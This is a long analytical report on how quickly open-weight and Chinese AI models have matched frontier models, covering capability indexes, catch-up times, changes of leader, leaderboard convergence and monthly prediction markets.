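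Changes in the delay can also distort the trend. If leaders begin to hold models back for longer, the public lag shrinks even though followers have not improved any faster. scaling01 thought this was the most likely reason Chinese developers seemed to catch up in July 2026, and suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Both companies had released models with these names by late October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.1 an ECI of 166 and put GPT-6 Astra in joint first place. These releases fit the suspicion, but don't establish that either model was ready in July.

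The delay may have grown since then. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, a follower could match every model on the market and still be far behind the companies' internal models.

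Whether unreleased models should count depends on the purpose. A customer who wants to buy a model today can ignore them. For computer security, the relevant period starts when defenders get access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who wrote for Anthropic, think this head start ended with GLM-5.3, about five months after Mythos Preview was announced, because GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks without human help. The two models may not be equally good at this, however.

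### The dispute over Kimi K3

The dispute over Kimi K3 in July 2026 also centred on the disagreement between the two indexes. On launch day, Axios wrote that China appeared to be "rapidly erasing" the American lead, and a day later it declared the lead gone. Moonshot AI had published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

Twenty-four of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent (using software tools to carry out tasks with many steps). None tested cybersecurity or the handling of very long texts, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics benchmark among them. The selection supported the claim that K3 was near the frontier in coding, but couldn't support a claim about general capability.

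scaling01 calculated K3's lag on two indexes. For each, the range runs between the ages of the two American models whose scores were just above and just below K3's. The trend figures compare fitted lines for the two countries.

| Index | Neighbouring American models | Lag between them | Lag on trend lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
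| ECI (preliminary) | GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The main reason for the difference is the choice of tests. K3 is strong at agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of Artificial Analysis' index. The ECI also includes FrontierMath, where K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Artificial Analysis also sets the weight of each test by hand, while the ECI relies less on hand-set weights.

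A short lag on Artificial Analysis' index can still be meaningful. scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which may be the right measure for a company that wants a coding assistant. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. If they are right, open-weight models lagged further behind in practical work in January 2025 than benchmarks suggested at the time, and that lag has since shrunk.

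K3's September ECI of 157.3 settled part of the dispute. It was higher than the preliminary 155.5 that scaling01 had calculated from Epoch AI's first tests and some of Moonshot AI's own results, but the resulting lag of 4.4 months was still about three times the lag on Artificial Analysis' index.

Some commentators had been sceptical from the start. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* noted that Moonshot AI itself did not place K3 at the frontier. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that its preliminary ECI was exactly on the trend for Chinese models. The September score is 1.8 points higher, or about a month and a half of progress at Moonshot AI's usual pace. Epoch AI had also revised other models' scores by then, so K3 may have been slightly ahead of the trend or still on it.

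In cybersecurity, K3 was clearly behind the best American models. AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also tested K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of about 20 of these flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while K3 turned none into such attacks.

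A model can be months behind the frontier and still have crossed a capability threshold that matters. Transformer had inferred from K3's distance to the frontier that it probably lacked dangerous hacking abilities. But K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, and AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found something similar on a test of long attacks. No publicly evaluated model had solved any of the test by the end of 2025. Closed models began to do so in early 2026, and K3 has since done so too.

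The frontier then advanced quickly. In September's data, K3 was 4.4 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. By November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which had a record ECI of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), almost 17 points above K3's September score. At the trend of 14 points a year, that is more than a year of progress. The jump did not change K3's backward lag.

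## How long have past catch-ups taken?

Open-weight developers have matched most of the recent frontier models within two to ten months of release. The exception is GPT-4, which took 16 months to match. By Epoch AI's ECI scores of 1 September 2026, 18 models raised the frontier between March 2023 and June 2026, and open-weight models had matched 15 of them.

### The catalogue

For each of the 18, the table lists the first open-weight model with an ECI score at least as high. The last five rows use other followers or other measures.

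| Target | Released | First follower to match it | Date | Months | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | Llama 3.1-405B | 23 Jul 2024 | 16.3 | ECI, open-weight |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B | 23 Jul 2024 | 4.8 | ECI, open-weight |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B | 23 Jul 2024 | 3.4 | ECI, open-weight |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B | 23 Jul 2024 | 2.3 | ECI, open-weight |
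| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | Phi-4 | 12 Dec 2024 | 5.7 | ECI, open-weight |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 4.3 | ECI, open-weight |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 25 Jul 2025 | 7.2 | ECI, open-weight |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 25 Jul 2025 | 3.8 | ECI, open-weight |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 9.4 | ECI, open-weight |
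| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 7.6 | ECI, open-weight |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 8.4 | ECI, open-weight |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 6.4 | ECI, open-weight |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 7.9 | ECI, open-weight |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 7.1 | ECI, open-weight |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 5.3 | ECI, open-weight |
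| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | none by 1 Sep 2026 | – | over 5.9 | ECI, open-weight |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | none by 1 Sep 2026 | – | over 4.3 | ECI, open-weight |
| Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | none by 1 Sep 2026 | – | over 2.8 | ECI, open-weight |
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 13.8 | ECI within one point, Chinese |
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B | 19 Sep 2024 | 18.2 | ECI, Chinese |
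| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | OPT-175B | 2 May 2022 | 23.1 | similar size, open-weight |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | an academic team | 2021 | 7 (nearly matched) | near-reproduction |
| Mythos Preview | 7 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 0.5 | AISI's hacking tests, closed rival |

The 15 completed catch-ups on the ECI average 6.7 months, or 6.0 without GPT-4. Their median is 6.4 months.

The table uses K3's launch date. Counting to the promised release of its weights instead would add 0.4 months to each of K3's three entries. Epoch AI does not specify in its data whether Z.ai's GLM-5.1 is open-weight. If it is, an open-weight model matched GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro 13 days before K2.6 did.

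The 15 cases are not independent, because only seven follower models produced them. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B passed four frontier models on one day and K3 passed three, so a single release can change several entries. Without Llama 3.1-405B, though, the catch-up date for GPT-4 would be only one day later, because Mistral AI's Large 2 passed it then.

Estimates of catch-up time also depend on which models are chosen as targets. Open-weight models took an average of 8.2 months to match the four best-known targets since late 2024 (o1, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), but only 6.0 months to match the five others they have matched since then. Four of those five raised the frontier by two points or less, soon after a bigger step. The next strong follower usually passed both steps at once, so the smaller one, which came later, had a shorter catch-up time. A forecaster who counts only famous models will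 therefore overestimate the catch-up time for a typical new record by about two months.

### Why the times exceed the four-month lag

Epoch AI's headline figure for early 2026 put open-weight models four months behind the frontier. From January to May that year, open-weight models matched o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, taking 8.0 months on average to catch up.

Part of the difference comes from the lenient rule for ties, since Epoch AI's average rises to six months under the strict rule. Most of the rest comes from the difference between backward lag and catch-up time.

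On launch day, K3 matched Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were 7.9, 7.1 and 5.3 months old. Its backward lag was only 4.4 months, counted from GPT-5.4 Pro, the first model it failed to match. On the day a follower comes out, its backward lag is always shorter than its catch-up time for any frontier model it has just matched, because the lag is counted from a newer model.

The two measures can differ widely even when both are correct. When the open-weight model Llama 3.1-405B came out in July 2024, its backward lag was 1.1 months, counted from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it was also the first open-weight model to catch up to GPT-4, which had taken 16 months.

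### How exact are the dates?

Some of the matches are very narrow. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking passed Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.14 points, and Llama 3.1-405B passed GPT-4o by 0.17. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for these models are about five or six points wide, so it is uncertain whether either follower was ahead.

GPT-5 is the easiest case to examine because Epoch AI fixes its score at 150 and gives it no interval in the September data. K2.6 scored 151.0, with an interval of 149.4 to 152.6, so it may have been slightly worse than GPT-5. GLM-5.2, in June 2026, was the first open-weight model whose whole interval was above 150. A cautious analyst could therefore put GPT-5's catch-up time at 10.3 months instead of 8.4.

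Other dates could move earlier. If scores within one point count as equal, four of the 15 catch-up times change:

| Target | Strict rule | Within one point | Follower within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.3 months | 14.8 months | Qwen2-72B |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.7 months | 3.0 months | Qwen2.5-72B |
| o1 | 7.2 months | 5.3 months | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) |
| o3 | 9.4 months | 6.7 months | Kimi K2 Thinking |

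Small score differences can also change the result under the one-point rule. GLM-5.2 scored 1.04 points below Gemini 3 Pro. If it had scored 0.04 points higher, Gemini 3 Pro's catch-up time would have been 6.9 months instead of 7.9.

The rule also explains why GPT-4 has two Chinese entries, since Epoch AI applied it to get 14 months. In the September scores, DeepSeek-V2, the Chinese model from May 2024, is 1.6 points below GPT-4. The first Chinese model to score higher is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released four months after DeepSeek-V2.

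Overlapping intervals are not enough to show that two models are level. K3 scored five points lower than Fable 5, but their intervals overlap slightly, so treating overlap as parity would mean that an open-weight model matched Fable 5 after 37 days.

Missing scores are another source of error. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within 0.6 points of o3 in December 2025. DeepSeek released a variant, V3.2-Speciale, on the same day, also with open weights, but it has no ECI score. If it was even slightly better than the standard version, o3's catch-up time was 7.5 months rather than 9.4.

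Together, these doubts make a typical entry uncertain by one to three months. That could decide a forecasting question with a fixed deadline, but it doesn't change the general pattern that an open-weight match usually comes within a year and has never come within two months.

### GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1

The ECI data start in 2023, so earlier catch-ups have to be measured in other ways. OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. In Epoch AI's records, the first open-weight model of that size is Meta's OPT-175B, which came out 23 months later, in May 2022. Meta trained it with somewhat more compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-3. DeepMind had described a larger model, Gopher, 18 months after GPT-3, but did not release it.

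Meta's model matched GPT-3 in size, which is a weaker test than matching its scores. The model may have been worse than GPT-3 when it came out, in which case catching up took longer than 23 months. The comparison at least suggests that open-weight developers have become faster. They needed about two years to match GPT-3, 16 months for GPT-4 and less than ten months for every later frontier model they have matched.

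AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an example from outside language models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, although DeepMind had made little information public. Fully matching it may have required much more time, because the last part of a gap can take much longer to close than the first.

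DeepSeek's R1 came out 34 days after the full version of OpenAI's o1, and many people remember its release as the moment when a Chinese company caught up. But R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI and o1 scored 142.7, and their intervals do not overlap. No open-weight model matched o1's score for another six months.

R1 did match the earlier members of the o1 family, o1-preview and o1-mini, after 4.3 months. Whether DeepSeek's R1 caught up after one month, after four months or not at all therefore depends on which version of o1 is meant, and a question that refers only to "o1" is ambiguous.

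R1 was still a very quick switch to reasoning models, faster than many American companies managed, according to Interconnects. Anthropic's first reasoning model in Epoch AI's list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out five weeks after R1. Interconnects contrasts R1 with K3, which it sees as the result of scaling up known methods. R1 is a poor guide to the usual catch-up time because a new kind of training gave a fast follower an unusual chance to catch up.

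### How soon did rivals match Mythos Preview?

Closed rivals can catch up much faster than open-weight followers. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. AISI tested both on its 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which no model had completed before Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two. GPT-5.5 did better on a range of shorter hacking challenges.

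Under a strict rule, GPT-5.5 fell short of Claude Mythos on the simulated attack, but ten runs are too few to reliably distinguish the two models. A model with a true success rate of 30% would complete two runs or fewer in about 38% of ten-run tests. AISI placed the two models at a similar level, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports, and noted that the simulated network had no active defences.

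A match after 16 days cannot be the result of imitation. The final training run alone takes about three months in Epoch AI's rough illustration, so OpenAI must have been far along with GPT-5.5 when Anthropic announced its model. Llama 3.1-405B, which passed GPT-4o after 2.3 months, was probably also well under way when GPT-4o appeared. Very short catch-up times mostly show that two companies were working on similarly strong models at the same time, so they are weak evidence of how long a follower needs to respond to an unexpected breakthrough.

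The answer for open-weight models depends on what counts as matching. K3 completed the same simulated attack 3.3 months after Anthropic's announcement, but only once in ten attempts, and on average it made much less progress than the best American models. A forecasting question would have resolved Yes in July 2026 if it required one full completion, but not if it required equal average performance.

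A closed rival also caught up with Mythos Preview unusually quickly. On the ECI, it took more than eleven months for another company to match GPT-4. Google took 3.4 months to pass o1 and the same to pass GPT-5. Another company passed o3 after seven months, although xAI's Grok 4 had come within 0.15 points of it in less than three.

### Developers that fell short

The catalogue shows how long it took until the first open-weight developer matched each frontier model, but it does not cover developers that tried and failed. Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI account for all 15 matches. At least 14 other developers have released open-weight models that Epoch AI scored, and none was first to match a frontier model, except possibly Z.ai.

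Many of the others never aimed for the frontier, so five out of 19 should not be read as a success rate. Salesforce's XGen-7B, for example, was too small to compete with GPT-4. A fairer test is to check large developers against the same targets. The table covers the 11 of the 18 frontier models that were at least a year old on 1 September 2026. It shows how many of them each developer matched within twelve months, counting its closed models as well as its open-weight ones.

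| Developer | Matched within 12 months | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 10 of 11 | GPT-4 |
| xAI | 10 of 11 | GPT-4 |
| DeepSeek | 9 of 11 | GPT-4, o3 |
| Meta | 7 of 11 | GPT-4, o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Mistral AI | 4 of 11 | GPT-4 and all six from o1-mini to GPT-5 |
| Any open-weight developer | 10 of 11 | GPT-4 |

DeepSeek missed o3 by only eight days, so its score could easily have been ten. Mistral AI's low score reflects lags of many months. In December 2023 it had the best open-weight model, Mixtral 8x7B, which was nine months behind the frontier. When it released Mistral Medium 3.5 in April 2026, its backward lag was 16 months.

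Meta fell back and then recovered. In July 2024 Llama 3.1-405B was about one month behind the frontier, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models. Llama 4 Maverick followed in April 2025 and scored 133.0. That was no better than DeepSeek-V3, which was three months older, and 11.6 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released six days earlier. Epoch AI has no score for a larger version, Llama 4 Behemoth, but notes press reports that Meta was discussing whether to drop it in favour of a closed model.

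Meta's backward lag grew to almost 19 months by early April 2026, then fell to 4.6 months with the release of Muse Spark. But Muse Spark is closed, so a forecaster tracking only open-weight models would not count Meta's recovery.

Using a lot of training compute did not guarantee a model near the frontier. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-180B in September 2023. Epoch AI estimates that it used nearly five times the training compute of Meta's Llama 2-70B, released seven weeks earlier, but it scored about two points lower. Both models were far below GPT-4.

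### What a list of successes leaves out

The table of five developers still suffers from survivorship bias, the error of judging from cases that lasted or succeeded while overlooking failures, because all five were releasing new models in 2026. It omits the Chinese company 01.AI, whose Yi-34B was briefly the best open-weight model in November 2023. The company's later flagships, Yi-Large and Yi-Lightning, were closed and have no ECI scores. Anyone choosing large followers in late 2023 might well have picked 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, and neither has a scored model that matches even GPT-4.

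How much this matters depends on the question. If a forecaster wants to know whether any open-weight developer will match a new frontier model, each frontier model is one case, and the failures of single companies do not matter as long as someone succeeds. The catalogue is a fair starting point for that question because it includes every model that raised the frontier on the ECI. If the question names one company, the record of the whole group is too optimistic.

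Historical anecdotes are the most biased source. Writers mention AlphaFold 2 and o1 because followers came close so quickly. Breakthroughs that nobody reproduced for years make less striking stories, and anecdotes don't list the attempts that failed. The seven-month follow-up to AlphaFold 2 therefore shows that catching up quickly is possible, but it doesn't provide a base rate.

The median of 6.4 months is probably too low because it leaves out the censored cases (GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5), for which no catch-up has been observed yet.

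The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool in medical statistics, uses the incomplete cases without guessing how they will end. It counts each model as unmatched for as long as anyone has observed it, and then removes it from the calculation:

1. After 71 days, all 18 models were still under observation and unmatched. Then a follower matched GPT-4o, so the share still unmatched fell to 17/18, or 94%.
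2. Fable 5 leaves the calculation at 84 days, its age on 1 September. That leaves 16 models.
3. After 105 days a follower matched GPT-4 Turbo, one of those 16. The share still unmatched fell to 17/18 × 15/16, or 89%.

Continuing in this way, the share falls below one half after 217 days, so the corrected median is 7.1 months, about three weeks longer than the simple one. The correction is small because only three of the 18 cases are incomplete. It would have been much larger in early 2024, when the list contained only GPT-4 and nobody had yet matched it. There were no completed catch-ups to average then, and the only sound conclusion was that GPT-4's catch-up time would be longer than its age.

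The method assumes that the three unmatched models resemble the earlier ones. This looks reasonable for GPT-5.4 Pro, because K3 was only 1.2 points behind it. But Fable 5 was 5.2 points ahead of K3, a wider gap than the one between o1 and R1, which took open-weight developers six months to close.

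## How often does the lead change hands?

Followers usually match a frontier model within a year, but few developers have ever taken first place. Between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and September 2026, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google led on the ECI, and the lead passed between them nine times. No Chinese developer has led. The Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes, often has a different leader, so a forecast about "the best model" depends heavily on which ranking is used to judge it.

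### Leaders on the ECI

Each row below covers an unbroken period in which one developer had the highest-scoring model, based on the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Leader | From | Model that took the lead | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
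| OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 200 |
| Google | 31 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 216 |
| Google | 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | Fable 5 | 84 by 1 Sep 2026, unfinished |

OpenAI led for 80% of this time, Anthropic for 16% and Google for 3%. The median completed period in the lead was 84 days. OpenAI's median was 200 days, and no rival's completed period lasted longer than 84 days.

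Individual models lose first place much sooner than companies do, because a leading company often beats its own record. Of the 17 models that raised the frontier after GPT-4, eight were OpenAI models that replaced another OpenAI model. Epoch AI found that the models after GPT-4 led for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days, or 104 using the later release date for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the September data. A forecaster who treats seven weeks as the typical lead for a company will expect far too many changes of leader.

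To forecast next month's leader, it is more useful to know how often the company leading at the end of one month still led at the end of the next. On the September scores, it did in 32 of 41 cases, or 78%. OpenAI kept the lead 27 of the 32 times it held it, and Anthropic and Google together kept it five of nine times. The same company led at the start and end of a twelve-month period in 16 of 30 cases, but these periods overlap so much that they amount to only a few independent cases.

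Some of the lead changes are doubtful because the margins were small. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, and Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8. If a new leader had to win by more than one point, only six of the nine changes would remain, and OpenAI would still have been ahead in September 2026.

The order of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro has reversed twice. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken the lead by 161 points to 160. Bogaart and colleagues announced a finding about GPT-4's record lead in July, and the data behind it put GPT-5.5 Pro back in front by 161.3 to 161.0. By September Fable 5 was ahead again. Both reversals came from refits of the index, not from a new release. A forecasting question about the leader in June 2026 could therefore have resolved either way, depending on the day someone checked.

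The count since September is less certain. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 held the record in November. Earlier in the autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached first place, either alone or tied. *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio, calls the model's score a record. If GPT-6 Astra led alone for a time, the total rises from nine changes to eleven.

### Has every leader been American?

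Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. It counts Google DeepMind as American, although the company's headquarters are in London. Only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have led since December 2025, so the finding still held in November 2026.

Other developers have come close to the lead. xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.6 points below the leader, OpenAI's o3-pro, when it was released in July 2025. The stronger Grok 4 Heavy has no score, but if it would have beaten o3-pro, xAI was briefly the fourth developer to lead, until OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks later. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B came within 1.0 points of the lead in July 2024. xAI and Meta are American, like the developers that have led. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking came closest among Chinese models, at 2.7 points behind the leader on its release in July 2025.

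None of the nine changes put a Chinese developer in the lead, which suggests that such a change is unlikely but doesn't rule it out. If each change had a 20% chance of putting a Chinese developer in front, all nine would still go to American developers about 13% of the time.

### First place by popular vote

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows users two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings similar to those of chess players. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes, leaving out ties, is

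share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The Next Web (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with a rating of 1,503, while a model from China's ByteDance had 1,464. By the formula, users would prefer the Anthropic model about 56% of the time. A clear lead in the table can therefore mean a small difference in what users experience.

OpenAI led the ECI throughout that month. The two rankings can easily differ, because Epoch AI leaves ratings like Arena's out of the ECI, which needs benchmarks scored between 0 and 1. They also measure different things, since Arena's users ask whatever they like and judge the answers themselves, while most benchmarks have tasks with known solutions.

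Arena also has specialised leaderboards, such as WebDev Arena, where models build web pages. According to scaling01, Kimi K3, a model from a Chinese developer, took first place there.

The Next Web reports that DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since. But on the ECI, R1 was three points behind o1, and no Chinese model has led. The claim may be true of some other ranking, but a forecaster would need to know which one before using it as a base rate.

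### The monthly markets

Traders can bet on which company will be first on Arena at the end of each month. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, the market for June 2026, attracted 7,380 traders and about $5 million in trades. Its rule has three steps:

1. At noon Eastern time on 30 June, the company with the highest-ranked model wins.
2. If models share the top rank, the higher rating wins, including any decimals that the table does not show.
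3. If the ratings are also equal, the company whose name comes first in the alphabet wins.

The rule also requires style control to be off. Style control is a statistical adjustment that estimates how much users favour long or heavily formatted answers and removes this effect from the ratings. Suppose model A is rated 1,480 and model B 1,470, but 15 of A's points come from its longer answers. A ranks first with style control off, but turning it on puts B ahead by five points. Arena turns style control on by default, so a trader who looks only at the default table could bet on the wrong company, even if the ratings don't change before the deadline.

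Tie-breaks matter less under the June rule than they used to. Accrue's listing of the October 2025 market, *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, ranked companies with equal ratings alphabetically, so Google would have beaten OpenAI if both had shown 1,450. Under the June rule, OpenAI would win that tie if its unrounded rating was 1,450.4 and Google's was 1,449.8.

Google won in October 2025 and again in December, in a market that used style control, listed in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* Anthropic was first on Arena by March, so these results suggest at least one change of leader in five months. They are too few to show how often Arena's leader keeps first place from one month to the next. The ECI's 78% is a rough substitute, but it describes a different ranking, which OpenAI led on both the October and December dates.

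The results also don't show how often the favourite won. Measuring that would require prices from a fixed time before each deadline, such as a month. The final prices on Accrue are 100% for Google and 0% for everyone else, so a record based on final prices would make it look as if the favourite always won. Trading volume can't replace the earlier prices. In October, traders exchanged $1.1 million on Microsoft, which lost, and only $417,000 on Google.

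### A more crowded field

Few companies have led, but many have moved closer to the leader on Arena. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studied 422 models from 59 organisations, using Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61% and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The gaps are averages over eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

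Part of this could happen without anyone catching up. When a leaderboard lists more models, the 10th is likely to be closer to the first. Raman and colleagues therefore also counted developers. The number with a model within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, and the number within 200 points grew 1.4-fold, so the crowding is not simply due to a few companies releasing many models each. But a model 100 points behind would still lose about 64% of votes against the leader.

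The ECI does not show the same crowding. In the September 2026 scores, the gap between first and 10th place grew from 4.0 points at the end of July 2024 to 6.0 points two years later, while the gap between first and 20th shrank only from 8.9 to 8.2. This is most likely because many models now answer ordinary questions well enough to satisfy Arena's users, while the ECI includes harder tests that still separate them. Anyone who reports that the field is converging should therefore say which measure they used.

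A model can also lose a high rank quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second of 156 models on the ECI when Anthropic released it in February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model later fell to 42nd of 248.

Raman and colleagues also looked at which models people use, with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies. They measured the "effective number" of developers, which is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Two developers with half the market each give an effective number of 2, while a split of 90% to 10% gives 1.2. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number grew 2.7-fold for developers and 2.4-fold for models.

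Models within 150 Arena points of the leader received 70% of the usage on OpenRouter. A leader 150 points ahead would still win about 70% of votes, so many of OpenRouter's users choose models that are clearly not first. They may care about price or one particular skill. But OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to switch between companies, and some let the service choose a model for them, so its data are weak evidence about the market as a whole.

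Raman and colleagues found that developers' models kept some distinct strengths and weaknesses, after correcting for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed above or below expectation in every quarter. Google's and Meta's models, for example, tended to be relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and mathematics. These differences grew and then shrank, so it is unclear whether they will last.

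### Do developers improve most where they trail?

Raman and colleagues examined 106 times when one of 12 developers replaced its best model. In each category, they compared the old model's gap to its best rival with the new model's improvement. They controlled for lasting differences between developers in each category and for changes that affected a whole category in a given quarter.

The catch-up coefficient was 0.48. For every 10 points further a developer trailed in a category, its next model typically improved there by an extra 4.8 points. The coefficient compares larger gaps with smaller ones, and the leader may also improve in the meantime, so it does not mean that a new model closes 48% of the gap to the leader.

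The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers. It was 0.46 for 2025 releases and 0.85 for 2026 releases. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 0.33 to 0.95, so the coefficient's sign is much better established than its size.

Chance could produce a similar pattern through regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low measurement to be followed by a more normal one. If bad luck in the voting makes an old model's rating 10 points too low, its gap and its successor's improvement will both look 10 points too large. Raman and colleagues corrected for this using Arena's estimates of the error in its ratings, which lowered the coefficient only from 0.487 to 0.480.

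They also tested how large the effect could be by splitting 116,257 votes from April to July 2025 at random into two halves and rating the same models separately on each half. Since no model had changed, any apparent catching up between the halves had to come from chance. Over 20 splits, the false coefficient averaged 0.10, far below 0.48. The test covered only three of the eight categories, but it makes voting noise an unlikely explanation for most of the result.

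It can't exclude another kind of regression to the mean, in which a developer releases a model that really is unusually weak in mathematics and then returns to its normal level with the next one. The study's figures fit this possibility. When Raman and colleagues separated the old model's rating from its best rival's, developers improved more where their own model had been weak, but a stronger rival did not predict a better new model. A developer could produce this pattern by fixing its own weaknesses without paying attention to competitors.

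The study cannot show that leaderboards, or competition in general, cause developers to catch up, because rivalry and technical progress developed together and there is no comparable industry without leaderboards. Copying, shared research and growing budgets could also help them catch up.

### How a field can close up behind the same leader

Raman and colleagues also give conditions under which the gaps would disappear completely. In their mathematical model, developers divide their investment among several capabilities, and each tries to win as many comparisons as it can for its money. All gaps eventually shrink to zero if two things are true. First, returns must diminish, so that further investment eventually adds almost nothing to anyone's capabilities. Second, developers must direct enough of their improvement to the areas where they trail. Adding up over all developers and capabilities,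 this means

sum of (gap × improvement) ≥ β × sum of (gap²)

where β is some fixed positive number. Suppose β is 0.1 and the only follower trails by 100 points in coding and 20 in mathematics. The right-hand side is then 1,040. Gains of 10 points in coding and 2 in mathematics just meet the condition. A gain of 12 points in mathematics alone gives only 240, so the same total improvement fails when it goes to the wrong place.

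Without diminishing returns, a follower can keep catching up and still never lead. Suppose it starts 200 points behind and each of its releases closes 48% of the gap, while the leader gains 24 points between releases. The gap falls to 128 points, then 91, then 71, and eventually settles at 50, because the follower then gains 24 points per release, as many as the leader. The gap has shrunk by three quarters, but the lead hasn't changed hands, and it wouldn't even with ten such followers close behind.

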